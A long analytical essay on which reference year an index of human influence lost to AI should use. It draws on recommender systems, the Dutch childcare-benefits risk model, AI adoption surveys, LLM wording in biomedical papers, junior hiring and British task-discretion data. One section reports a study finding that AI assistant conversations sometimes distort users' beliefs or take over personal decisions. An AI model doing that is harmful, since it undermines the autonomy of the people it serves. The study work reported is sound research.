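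Advertising followed. When someone searches on Google, advertisers bid for a place beside the results, and the software multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click. Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 for a click and has a predicted chance of 1 per cent, while a charity bids $1 and has a predicted chance of 3 per cent. The charity wins, because showing its advertisement is worth 3 cents on average and showing the shop's is worth 2. In 2007, 2010 and 2013, engineers at Microsoft and Google published papers on how they trained software to make such predictions. Google earned more than $40 billion from advertising in 2012.

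Software also chose much of what people read and watched. YouTube's engineers reported in 2010 that recommendations, which relied heavily on which videos the same people watched, led to about 60 per cent of clicks on videos from the home page. In 2012 the company began to favour videos that kept people watching over those that only drew clicks. Cristos Goodrow, its vice-president of engineering, later wrote that views immediately fell by 20 per cent. Facebook said in 2013 that its ranking picked about 300 of the roughly 1,500 posts waiting for the average user at each visit.

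The ranking could affect people slightly even then. For a week in January 2012, Facebook's researchers hid some of the cheerful or gloomy posts from the feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. People who saw fewer cheerful posts used fewer cheerful words, though only by about one word in a thousand. A newspaper editor could not have run such an experiment on each reader separately.

It is hard to say how much human influence all this removed. A customer whose card the software blocks can phone the bank, and before Falcon the bank's fixed rules would have blocked many cards too. Nobody chose advertisements for each search before software did. People probably did lose some control over what they read and watched when the feeds replaced a list of the latest posts, but a television viewer in 1975 chose among a few channels that somebody else scheduled.

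Whether 2012 can serve as the last year before AI also depends on what counts as machine learning. If any rule fitted to data counts, then credit scores do too, and the last year before AI was in the 1950s or earlier. If only networks with millions of parameters count, 2012 is early enough. Most people would draw the line somewhere in between, perhaps at software that engineers keep retraining on new data. Card payments, online advertising and share trading all used such software before 2012.

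### American companies and agencies before 2020

The main argument for 2019 is that AI still affected few organisations, and surveys of companies offer some support. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a 2018 survey that asked 850,000 American firms about five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, voice recognition, the processing of written language, and self-steering vehicles like those that move goods around warehouses. Fewer than 6 per cent of firms used any of them. But most very large firms did, so the share rises to just over 18 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

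Neither figure measures how much AI decided. A supermarket chain that tested voice recognition in one warehouse would count as a user, and all its cashiers would count as working for one. So at most 18 per cent of workers could have felt any effect from their own employer's AI, not counting those whose employers used a technology outside the list. For the great majority of American workplaces, 2018 was a year before AI, and 2019 probably was too.

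The federal government had gone further, at least in its plans. Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Government by Algorithm*, searched public sources between January and August 2019 for machine learning at the 142 largest civilian agencies. They found 157 projects at 64 of the agencies (45 per cent). Only 53 projects were in full use, and about ten agencies accounted for 70 per cent of the 157. The team's computer scientists could clearly rate only 12 per cent of the projects as technically sophisticated, but public documents gave too little detail to judge 61 per cent.

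More than 7,000 companies file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, too many for its staff to read closely. One of the commission's systems, trained on past filings and enforcement cases, predicts which companies may have manipulated their earnings. Staff consider its results alongside some 200 other measures before deciding whom to investigate. Because people still make the decision, and had read only a fraction of the reports before the software arrived, a reference year of 2019 would do little harm in this case.

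Viewing habits had changed much more. Netflix executives reported in 2015 that recommendations led to about 80 per cent of the hours people watched. In January 2018 YouTube's chief product officer put the share at more than 70 per cent for YouTube, where users had been watching a billion hours a day since late 2016. Software was therefore suggesting roughly 700 million hours of YouTube viewing a day before 2019 began. Viewers could still ignore the suggestions, and some welcomed them, so the figure does not measure how much control people had lost. But an index of AI's part in culture that starts in 2019 would begin after most of the rise.

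Language models were already in use in 2019. That October, Google began using one, BERT, to interpret about one in ten English searches in the United States. BERT did not write anything for users, so 2019 still came before generative AI entered everyday life.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The most serious objection to 2019 comes from the Netherlands, where a machine-learning system was involved in one of the worst failures of a European welfare state in recent decades. The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs. Parents estimate their income for the coming year and receive monthly advances. The benefits office, which was then part of the tax authority, calculates the final amount afterwards. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a parliamentary inquiry into the government's treatment of suspected fraud, blamed politicians for putting the financial risk of this arrangement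 on families. Politicians had also left out a hardship clause, so officials had no explicit power to depart from the rules.

One badly worded article of the law caused most of the harm. Officials read it to mean that a parent who had broken a condition, however slightly, was entitled to nothing, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €12,000 in a year, the benefit covered €11,000, and she could prove paying only €900 of the remaining €1,000. A proportionate rule would have reclaimed about €92, but the benefits office would have demanded the whole €11,000.

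Politicians had meanwhile been pressing the office to find fraud. In 2013 newspapers and broadcasters reported that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The tax authority set up teams to look for organised fraud, often at childminding agencies. When a team suspected an agency, officials could stop payments to all of its clients. In 2014 they stopped payments to about 300 families at one agency in Eindhoven. The national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the office had been disproportionately harsh on these parents.

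From April 2013 the office also used a risk-classification model to choose claims for checking. Ministerie van Financiën (2021), the Dutch finance ministry, explained the procedure in a letter to parliament:

1. Software with fixed rules calculated a draft award for every claim for rent or childcare benefit.
2. Before each month's payments, the model gave every draft a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained a mistake. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2.
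3. The office sent the highest-scoring claims to its staff, as many as they had time to check. Payment of a new claim, or of an increase to an old one, had to wait.
4. Staff compared the claim with the law and could ask for documents. They knew neither the score nor the reason for it.

Employees had built the model from thousands of old claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The model compared each new claim with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as income, debts to the office, whether the parent had a partner and how far the childcare was from home. The office regularly retrained it on new examples, many of which the model itself had selected. This resembles the ratchet that Harcourt described in policing, although the office weakened it by also checking some claims at random. The examples probably distorted the model in a second way, because if staff marked a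 claim as incorrect over a missing document, the model would learn to pick out people who had trouble with paperwork.

The model that selected benefit claims for checks used Dutch nationality as an indicator until October 2018 for childcare benefit and until April 2019 for rent benefit. Not having Dutch nationality raised a claim's score, though never enough on its own to select the claim. A July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, concluded that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Ministerie van Financiën (2022) then admitted that the model had also used the age of a person's citizen number to show how long they had lived in the country. Among the roughly 79,000 people whom staff checked between 2014 and 2019 on the model's selection, single people, people with low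 incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. Part of the reason may be that the poorest households receive the largest benefits.

#### How much the model caused

The model never stopped a payment by itself, and a study the government published in December 2024 played down its role. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports that the model selected almost 93,000 claims over nearly seven years, and that staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of these cases. The researchers compared a sample of them with cases that the office had chosen in other ways, and found no sign that staff had been harsher in the cases the model selected. For example, when parents did not fully answer a request for documents, staff sent a reminder in 71 of 221 childcare cases that the model had selected, but in only 14 of 197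 in the comparison group.

The study has weaknesses. Employees of the benefits office reviewed the files, though two outside professors checked the design and results. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. The study also covered only how staff treated people after selection, not whether the model was right to select them. Under such a law, being selected was itself a harm, because only families that were checked could lose their benefit over a missing receipt.

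Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, the compensation agency has recognised only about 5,500 as victims. The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents in all, so the model can have selected at most about one in seven of them. Most of the blame belongs to the law, to the officials and judges who read it strictly, and to the investigations of whole agencies. For a minority of the victims, the model's selection exposed them to that law.

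Its scores were also shared more widely than officials had first told parliament. The ministry found in 2022 that a team assessing reports of abuse had received the scores and could pass them on to fraud investigators. The accountancy firm PwC concluded a year later that this wider use had not directly led the office to cut anyone's benefit.

The Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, a Dutch parliamentary committee, called the childcare benefits affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Victims are still waiting for compensation. In September 2026 the minister responsible warned that it might miss its target of the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. The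 foundation that most victims choose was settling about 300 cases a month and needed to settle 675.

#### What an index would have recorded

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of a company's major decisions that AI mainly makes. The Dutch model would score zero on this measure because a person decided every case. But the model determined which cases people looked at, which is the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe. The families' individual control fell, while the office relied on its staff as much as before.

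The choice of year would then distort the Dutch figures much as it distorts the Australian ones. An index of people the model selected would be zero in 2012 and several thousand in 2019. The office stopped using the model in November 2019, because it needed the staff to deal with complaints, and abandoned it in July 2020. So an index starting in 2019 would show Dutch families regaining control the next year. It might show them losing it again later, since Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026) reports that the office halted its intensive checks in 2020 and has been restarting them in stages since 2025.

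### Two years next to a crisis

Neither year was ordinary everywhere. In 2012 the world was still recovering from the 2008 financial crisis. American unemployment averaged about 8 per cent, more than twice its 2019 level, and about a quarter of the workforce in Spain and Greece was unemployed. People who fear losing their jobs are in a weaker position to make demands, so employees probably had less say at work than usual. The American labour share was also near its lowest point since the official series began in 1947. An index that starts in 2012 could show human influence rising for several years simply because the economy recovered, which could hide an early loss of influence to AI.

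Collective steering was also weak in parts of Europe. Lenders dictated much of the Greek government's budget, and Italy's prime minister throughout 2012, Mario Monti, had never stood for election. Treating Italian or Greek democracy that year as normal would set the standard too low.

The year 2019 was calmer, and statisticians already use it as a baseline. Britain's statistics office, for instance, measured the economy's recovery against the last quarter of 2019. The difficulty is that some of the changes lockdowns brought in 2020 lasted. The economists Barrero, Bloom and Davis estimated that Americans worked 28 per cent of their paid days at home in mid-2023, about four times the share in 2019. Working at home may give people more control over their day, or managers may watch them through software, and neither change need involve AI.

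The pandemic pushed different kinds of influence in different directions. In November 2021 about 3 per cent of American employees left their jobs voluntarily, then a monthly record, so workers clearly had more bargaining power than employers for a while. Netflix gained about 37 million subscribers in 2020. If someone watched an hour of recommended video a day in 2019 and an hour and a half in 2021, software's part in their day grew by half, even if no engineer had changed the recommender.

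Researchers often deal with this problem by comparing groups. Suppose that between 2019 and 2026 the share of employees with a real say in their work falls by 8 points in jobs that AI can partly do and by 3 points in other jobs. The 5-point difference can be attributed to AI only if the pandemic affected both groups equally, and it did not. The jobs that language models can partly do are mostly office jobs, which are also the jobs that moved into people's homes in 2020. Plumbers and nurses were less affected by either change. I would trust the comparison more if it started in 2022, after the largest shift to home working, though that brings its own difficulties.

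Engstrom and colleagues recommended that an agency set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide without the software, and compare the results with the rest. Both sets come from the same year, so the method needs no past year and avoids the problem of the pandemic. If the Dutch office had done this with its selection of claims, it could have seen within months whom the model was singling out. The method cannot detect slow changes that affect both sets, such as staff losing the skill to judge a case on their own.

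### Which indicators have a value for each year

Old series cover both years, while measures of AI itself start too late for 2012 and surveys of employees often miss 2019.

| Indicator | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share, United States | Yes, near a record low | Yes |
| Expert ratings of democracy | Yes | Yes |
| Task discretion, British skills survey | Yes | No; surveys in 2017 and 2024 |
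| Share of American firms using AI | No | No; survey in 2018 |
| Federal agencies with machine-learning projects | No | 64 of 142 |
| Share of viewing that recommendations lead to | No; a partial YouTube figure from 2010 | No; company figures from 2015 and 2018 |
| Disempowering conversations with AI assistants | Impossible | Impossible |

The gaps in the middle of the table are a problem for choosing a reference year. The British survey is among the best records of individual control at work, but it has no figure for 2019, so anyone who chooses that year has to use the 2017 figure or guess at a value between surveys. The company figures for viewing are worse, because Netflix and YouTube released them when they chose to, counted different things and never published a yearly series. The last row has only recent figures. *Who's in Charge?* found that by November 2025 about 5 per cent of the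 conversations users had rated showed a mild potential to distort their picture of reality.

### The verdict on each test

2012 came before deep learning had an effect and before AI affected public benefits in the Netherlands, but AI was already affecting card payments, online advertising and social feeds. 2019 came before generative AI had an effect and before AI affected most small firms. By then, though, AI was already affecting the Dutch benefits office and video, where recommendations led to most viewing.

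Both years have adequate data in the long economic series. The 2012 data include almost no figures on the use of AI. This gap matters a good deal for advertising and feeds, where AI use was already well above zero, but little in areas where it was close to zero. The 2019 data are better on AI but worse on what employees themselves reported.

2012 was not an ordinary year in southern Europe, and it may not have been one in the United States. 2019 was ordinary, but comparing it with a later year requires separating the effects of AI from those of the pandemic, and nobody has a reliable way of doing that for office work.

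Either year can serve as the reference if its users list the ways algorithms were already influencing people. For 2012, the list would include lenders' reliance on credit scores, traffic fines issued without an officer's decision, and Facebook feeds that researchers had altered without users' knowledge. For 2019, it would also include the demands Robodebt was still sending to Australians and the cases of Dutch parents who had to repay a year's childcare benefits over a missing receipt.

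## Can late 2022 serve as the last moment before AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, giving millions of people access to a new kind of AI. Neither 2012 nor 2019 has such an exact date. Late 2022 is a good starting point for measuring the effects of generative AI, but a poor one for measuring human influence in general, because so much other software was already making decisions.

Even for generative AI, late 2022 is slightly too late for some uses. In June 2021 GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, began letting some of them try Copilot, which suggests code as they type. In August 2022 a man won a digital-art prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had made using Midjourney, an image generator. An index of how people write software should therefore start in early 2021. Far fewer people had used a language model to write ordinary prose by late 2022,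 and evidence from scientific papers suggests that this date is right for prose to within a few months.

### Words in biomedical papers

Scientists publish more than a million biomedical abstracts a year, and the public database PubMed keeps them with their dates. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 15 million of these abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Language models use certain words, such as "delves" and "showcasing", far more often than scientists used to. Some other researchers had asked a model to write sample abstracts and looked for published ones that resembled them, but their results depended on the model and instructions they chose. Kobak and colleagues needed no samples because they looked only at how the wording of published abstracts had changed.

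Their method resembles the calculation of excess deaths in a pandemic. For each word, they found the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022, extended the trend in a straight line to 2024, and subtracted the projected share from the actual one. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected it. An earlier version of the paper, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), reported that the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than projected. If nothing else had made the word more popular, scientists must have put at least 4.5 per cent of abstracts through a language model. Counting many such words together gives a higher minimum. In the published version, it is 13.5 per cent of all abstracts in 2024 and 40 per cent in some groups of papers.

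The pandemic also changed scientists' vocabulary, so 2021 and 2022 were not ordinary years. The earlier version found 189 words with unusually high use in 2021, compared with 382 in the first half of 2024. But nearly all the pandemic words related to a subject, such as "respiratory", while nearly all the 2024 words were stylistic. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its projected use by more than one percentage point. The pandemic is therefore an unlikely explanation for the change in vocabulary after ChatGPT's release.

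Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied a stronger version of the method to about 1.2 million full papers, using the trend from 2018 to 2022. Their example is the word "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50 of every 100 abstracts, and they had projected 33. The 17 extra abstracts must have come from the 67 that would otherwise have lacked the word. Even if a language model put "these" into every abstract it worked on, scientists must have used one for at least 17 in every 67 abstracts, or about a quarter. In general, if $q$ is the actual share and $p$ the projected share, the share $\beta$ of abstracts that went through a model is at least

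$$\beta \ge \frac{q-p}{1-p} = \frac{0.50-0.33}{1-0.33} \approx 0.25$$

They repeated this with groups of words and took the highest reliable minimum as their estimate. By this measure, scientists used a language model for 68 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, and for some part of 89 per cent of full papers. The monthly estimates start to rise in early 2023, as we would expect if ChatGPT was the cause.

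The estimates depend on how well a straight line predicts what scientists would have written without AI, and Holzwarth and colleagues warn that this prediction becomes less reliable with each year after 2022. Some people may pick up words that models overuse, so their own writing looks like a model's, while others use a model but avoid those words to hide it. The results are still plausible, since more than 70 per cent of researchers in a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used language models to help with writing. But the method will probably be of little use for papers written in 2035.

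Like other counts of AI use, the estimates don't show whether anyone has lost influence. In 2025 the estimated share of papers written with AI was 37 per cent for countries where most people speak English as a first language and 72 per cent for the rest. A researcher in Seoul who has a model correct her English may gain influence, because reviewers can follow her argument more easily. Before ChatGPT she had to struggle with a second language or pay an editor, so even in research, not everyone had an equal say in 2022.

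One detail suggests that AI is affecting scientists' judgement. In passages of equal length from December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of a language model in 68 per cent of those from discussion sections, but only 32 per cent of those from methods sections. Scientists interpret their results in the discussion, so a model that writes it could change what a paper concludes. Counting words can't show whether a model did that or only tidied the grammar.

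### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of AI and jobs, uses November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, as its reference month. It draws on records from ADP, which runs the payroll for many American companies. The main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms present in the data from January 2021 through June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, according to published ratings of each task, and compares employment in each group with its November 2022 level.

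By June 2026 the number of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had about 89 and the others about 110, or 19 per cent fewer in the exposed occupations. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, so there is no sign in the study of widespread job losses.

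The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because of dismissals. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work. If AI is the cause, firms have begun to rely less on beginners, who also lose the experience that might have made employers need them later.

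Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and others have proposed different causes. Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, point to interest rates in *Looking for the Ladder*. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), the US Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. Firms usually respond to a slowdown by hiring less, which hurts people looking for their first job. However, the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than, for example, construction jobs.

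Remote work is a stronger rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs that language models can help with are often ones people can do at home, where it is harder to train beginners. When considered separately, high exposure to either AI or remote work predicts that the junior share of new hires will fall by about 5 percentage points by 2025. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

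Their critics and supporters disagree partly because they use different records. Lambert and Schindler use online career profiles and job advertisements, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls. The payroll study found that the gap shrank only slightly after allowing for remote work, but much more after allowing for education. The table shows how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed from November 2022 to June 2026.

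| What the calculation allows for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates in the occupation | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

The last figure is uncertain enough that the true gap could be zero. It is hard to separate the effects of education and AI, because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. Graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as schooling they missed in the pandemic. But language models are good at textbook knowledge, so allowing for education may remove part of AI's effect.

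The payroll firms also differ from the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could easily be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of more than 20 points in both. AI may therefore explain part of the change in office work, but the evidence doesn't support a figure of 19 per cent for the whole economy.

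### When the decline began

If hiring was already falling before ChatGPT, an index that starts in November 2022 begins partway through a decline. The economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have started it. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, also date the deterioration of AI-exposed jobs to before the release.

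Pandemic hiring explains some of the early decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers grew faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed until about mid-2020, when the lead was about 13 points larger than in 2018–19. That extra lead had disappeared by November 2022. Relative employment in the most exposed occupations has since fallen to about 17 points below its 2018–19 level. The decline from the mid-2020 peak is about 30 points, but nearly half of that reverses the pandemic gain.

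This indicator was about the same in November 2022 as in the years before the pandemic, but partly by luck, because the boom had just worn off. Other indicators of people's position at work were far from normal. In November 2022 there were about 1.7 job vacancies for every unemployed American, compared with about 1.2 in 2019. Workers could demand more than usual, so an index of their bargaining power that starts that month would probably have fallen over the next two years even without AI. Conditions in Europe were also unusual, with British inflation reaching 11 per cent in October, which cut the value of most people's wages.

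### A survey question that changed

The US Census Bureau's survey, the main one on how many American firms use AI, has no figure for 2022. As the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains, the bureau asked from September 2023 to October 2025 whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 4.6 per cent at the start of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025, according to EIG, an American research group.

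In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI "in any business function", and the figure was 17.3 per cent. A bakery that had a chatbot write its advertisements all autumn could truthfully have answered no in September and yes in November. Such firms probably account for most of the rise of about 7 points in two months, since the old series had taken more than a year and a half to rise by 5. U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports figures between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026.

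Multiplying the old figures by 1.7, the ratio of 17.3 to 10, would give a longer series and raise the early 2024 figure from 4.6 per cent to about 8 per cent. But this assumes that firms' use of AI outside production grew as fast as their use within it, and nobody knows whether it did. Asking the same firms both questions for a few months would give a better conversion.

No conversion can supply the missing figure for the share of firms using AI in November 2022. It was not zero, because the Census question counts machine learning as AI and some firms had used that for decades. The 2018 survey of American firms cannot fill the gap either. It found that just under 6 per cent used at least one of five technologies, so joining the two series would suggest that fewer firms used AI in early 2024 than in 2018. Estimates also depend on whether firms are weighted by size. *The Microstructure of AI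 Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18 per cent of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32 per cent of workers.

### Conversations with no earlier record

Records of conversations with chatbots show how chatbots affect individual control more directly, but they begin even later. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used Claude to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions. It found possible severe distortion of beliefs in about 0.08 per cent of conversations. It found possible moderate or severe problems of any of the three kinds in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

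The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe problems rose over the year, sharply around June 2025. It also rose within subjects such as relationships, so a shift towards more personal topics does not fully explain the increase. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed, and users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. Users rated the potentially harmful conversations more favourably than the average one, so ratings are a poor way to detect harm.

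Chatbot records cannot have a value for late 2022, but other records might supply one. On one Reddit forum, founded in 2013, people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Researchers could apply the same ratings to its discussions from 2021, and might find that strangers gave moral verdicts as readily as chatbots do. Those ratings would provide at least one earlier figure, but only for public posts, so they would miss people who asked a friend or decided alone.

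### Feeds, scores and benefits in November 2022

The argument for late 2022 is weakest in fields where software was already deciding a great deal, such as ranked feeds. In September 2021 TikTok said that more than a billion people used it each month, and software picks nearly every video in its main feed. An index of how much software decides what people watch would miss some of the rise if it started in 2019, and more if it started in late 2022. A count of videos made by AI could safely start in late 2022, because it would be near zero then.

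Credit scoring shows how a new system can distort an index in the opposite direction. In October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac approved two newer credit scores for the mortgages they buy. The makers of one had used machine learning to score people with short credit histories. AI's recorded share of lending decisions will rise as lenders switch to that score, although it only replaces an older formula.

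Michigan's automatic fraud findings, Robodebt and the Dutch risk model had all ended by late 2022, so an index of wrongful automated decisions that started then would miss all three. If another government made the same mistake with a language model in 2027, the loss would look new in the index, although fixed rules had done similar damage before.

Losses of human influence before late 2022 don't affect an index that measures only change, as long as the older systems stay as they were, because those losses are the same in both years and cancel out. But if an office like the Dutch student grants agency replaced its fixed rules with a language model, an index of decisions made by AI would rise even though officials made no fewer decisions than before.

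Late 2022 is therefore most useful for measuring reliance on people in writing work, because scientists, clerks and copywriters had until then written nearly all their text themselves. It is much less useful for measuring individual control, which automated feeds, scores and benefit systems had already reduced. Anyone who uses it for both should publish two figures, because a single average would combine a field that was almost free of AI in November 2022 with others where software had been making decisions for decades.

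## How much does the measured loss depend on the starting year?

Britain's Skills and Employment Survey is one of the few records long enough to compare the candidate years on a single measure. Researchers have run it eight times since 1986, interviewing several thousand workers each time, and their figures on task discretion begin in 1992. In WISERD's *Who's thriving, who's struggling and who's stuck at the kitchen table*, Alan Felstead, who runs the survey, reports that 62 per cent of employees had high task discretion in 1992, 44 per cent in 2012 and 34 per cent in 2024. By 2024, the share had nearly halved from its 1992 level but had fallen by less than a quarter from its 2012 level.

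### Four questions about the job

Interviewers ask employees how much influence they personally have over how hard they work, what tasks they do, how they do them, and the quality standards they work to. In *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, Gallie, Felstead and colleagues score each answer as 4 for "a great deal", 3 for "a fair amount", 2 for "not much" or 1 for almost none. They average the four scores, round the result, and class employees who end up with a 4 as having high task discretion. A bus mechanic who answers "a great deal" three times and "a fair amount" once averages 3.75, which rounds to 4. One who answers "a fair amount" every time averages 3 and is not classed as having high task discretion.

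To turn the shares into an index, divide the figure for a given year, $x_t$, by the figure for the reference year, $x_r$:

$$I_t = 100 \times \frac{x_t}{x_r}$$

With 1992 as the reference year, the index for 2024 is 100 × 34/62, or 55. With 2012 it is 100 × 34/44, or 77. The fall from 1992 to 2024 is 28 percentage points, and 18 of them came before 2012, so an index that starts in 2012 leaves out nearly two-thirds of the fall.

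Gallie and colleagues show the shares for the years in between only as a line on a chart, but other reports on the survey fill in much of the series. *Job Control in Britain* (Inanc, Felstead and colleagues) gives the average score for each survey up to 2012, on a scale from 0 to 3. *Changing Patterns of Employee Involvement* (Gallie, Felstead and Green, 2002) gives the answers to each question up to 2001. Wired-Gov's *More work, less say* (2019) reports that the share with a great deal of influence over how they did their tasks fell by 18 points between 1992 and 2017, and by 5 points between 2012 and 2017. Subtracting from the 1992 share gives approximate figures for 2012 and 2017.

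| Survey | High task discretion | Average score (0–3) | A great deal of influence over how to do tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 62% | 2.44 | 57% |
| 1997 | Chart only | 2.27 | 50% |
| 2001 | Chart only | 2.18 | 43% |
| 2006 | Chart only | 2.18 | – |
| 2012 | 44% | 2.19 | About 44% |
| 2017 | Chart only | – | About 39% |
| 2024 | 34% | – | – |

Discretion fell quickly in the 1990s, hardly changed from 2001 to 2012, and then fell again. The answers to the four questions changed at different times. The share of workers with a great deal of influence over quality standards dropped from 70 to 51 per cent between 1992 and 1997 and was 52 per cent in 2001. The share with a great deal of influence over how hard they worked fell mostly after 1997, from 64 to 51 per cent. With 1997 as the reference year, a comparison with 2001 would show a large loss of control over effort but none over quality.

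### How the cut-off changes the size of the loss

The way researchers combine the answers matters almost as much as the year. Between 1992 and 2012, the share of employees with high discretion fell by 29 per cent, while the average score from the same questions fell by 10 per cent. The share fell faster because the cut-off is near the top of the scale, where most of the movement took place, so most of the people who lost influence still had some. For example, when employees were asked how much influence they had over how hard they worked, the share answering "a great deal" fell by 20 points from 1992 to 2001, and the share answering "a fair amount" rose by 16.

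Even the 10 per cent loss is partly arbitrary, because the scale has no natural zero. Scoring the same answers from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3 gives a fall in the average from 3.44 to 3.19, or 7 per cent. Percentage changes are safer for shares of employees, which do have a natural zero.

Inanc and colleagues also used a lower cut-off for high discretion in their report on the 2012 survey. They counted anyone who averaged "a fair amount", so the mechanic who gave that answer four times was in their high group but is not in the later one. Comparing the 2012 figure from their report with the 2024 figure from Gallie and colleagues would therefore wrongly show a collapse in discretion.

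### Is the fall since 2012 new?

Some of the change in an index would have happened anyway if the indicator was already falling. To allow for this, extend the prior trend forward, as Kobak and colleagues did with scientists' vocabulary. If $b$ is the yearly change before the reference year $r$, the prediction for a later year $t$ is

$$\hat{x}_t = x_r + b\,(t - r)$$

and the new part of the change is $x_t - \hat{x}_t$. From 1992 to 2012 the share with high discretion fell by 18 points in 20 years, or 0.9 points a year. Twelve more years at that rate take it from 44 to about 33 per cent in 2024. The actual figure was 34, so on this test nothing new has happened since 2012.

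The share fell by about 2 points a year until 2001 and then stayed at a similar level for eleven years, rather than falling steadily by 0.9 points a year. Anyone who takes only the flat years as the prior trend will predict 44 per cent for 2024 and conclude that the whole 10-point loss is new.

| Years used for the prior trend | Change per year, in points | Prediction for 2024 | Actual figure (34%) against the prediction |
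|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2012 | −0.9 | 33% | 1 point higher |
| 1992–2001 | About −2 | About 20% | About 14 points higher |
| 2001–2012 | About 0 | About 44% | About 10 points lower |
| 2012–2017 | About −0.8 | About 34% | About the same |

The flat years just before 2012 are a better guide to whether something changed afterwards than a twenty-year average, which mixes two quite different periods. Something probably did change, but an index of AI's effect also depends on when, and the decline was already under way by 2017. *Participation at Work in Britain*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, reported a further significant fall between the 2012 and 2017 surveys. Duncan Gallie, a sociologist at Oxford, wrote in an article for IPA, a British organisation that promotes employee involvement, that the change from 2017 to 2024 was a nearly linear continuation of that fall. The last row of the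 table, which is based on his description, is the most useful for testing whether generative AI has reduced discretion, and it shows no sign of a new cause.

The test is weak, however, because there was no survey between 2017 and 2024. If discretion had held steady until 2022 and then dropped sharply, the 2024 figure would be the same, and the pandemic happened in the gap too. The response rate also fell, from about half in 2012 and 2017 to 32 per cent in 2024. The researchers weight the answers by sex, age and occupation, but that can't correct for people who refused because their jobs left them too tired for a long interview. If many people refused for that reason, the true fall was larger.

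### Managers, monitoring and AI

Gallie and colleagues blame employers, who they say "undermined rather than encouraged" participation at work. This doesn't explain why employers did so, and Gallie himself calls for an investigation. In their 2002 paper, Gallie, Felstead and Green were more specific about the 1990s, linking the fall to changes in management practice. Professionals lost a good deal of discretion, as did people in construction, public administration and the health services. Employees who used computers for fairly routine work also lost discretion, possibly because managers had begun to use the equipment to monitor them.

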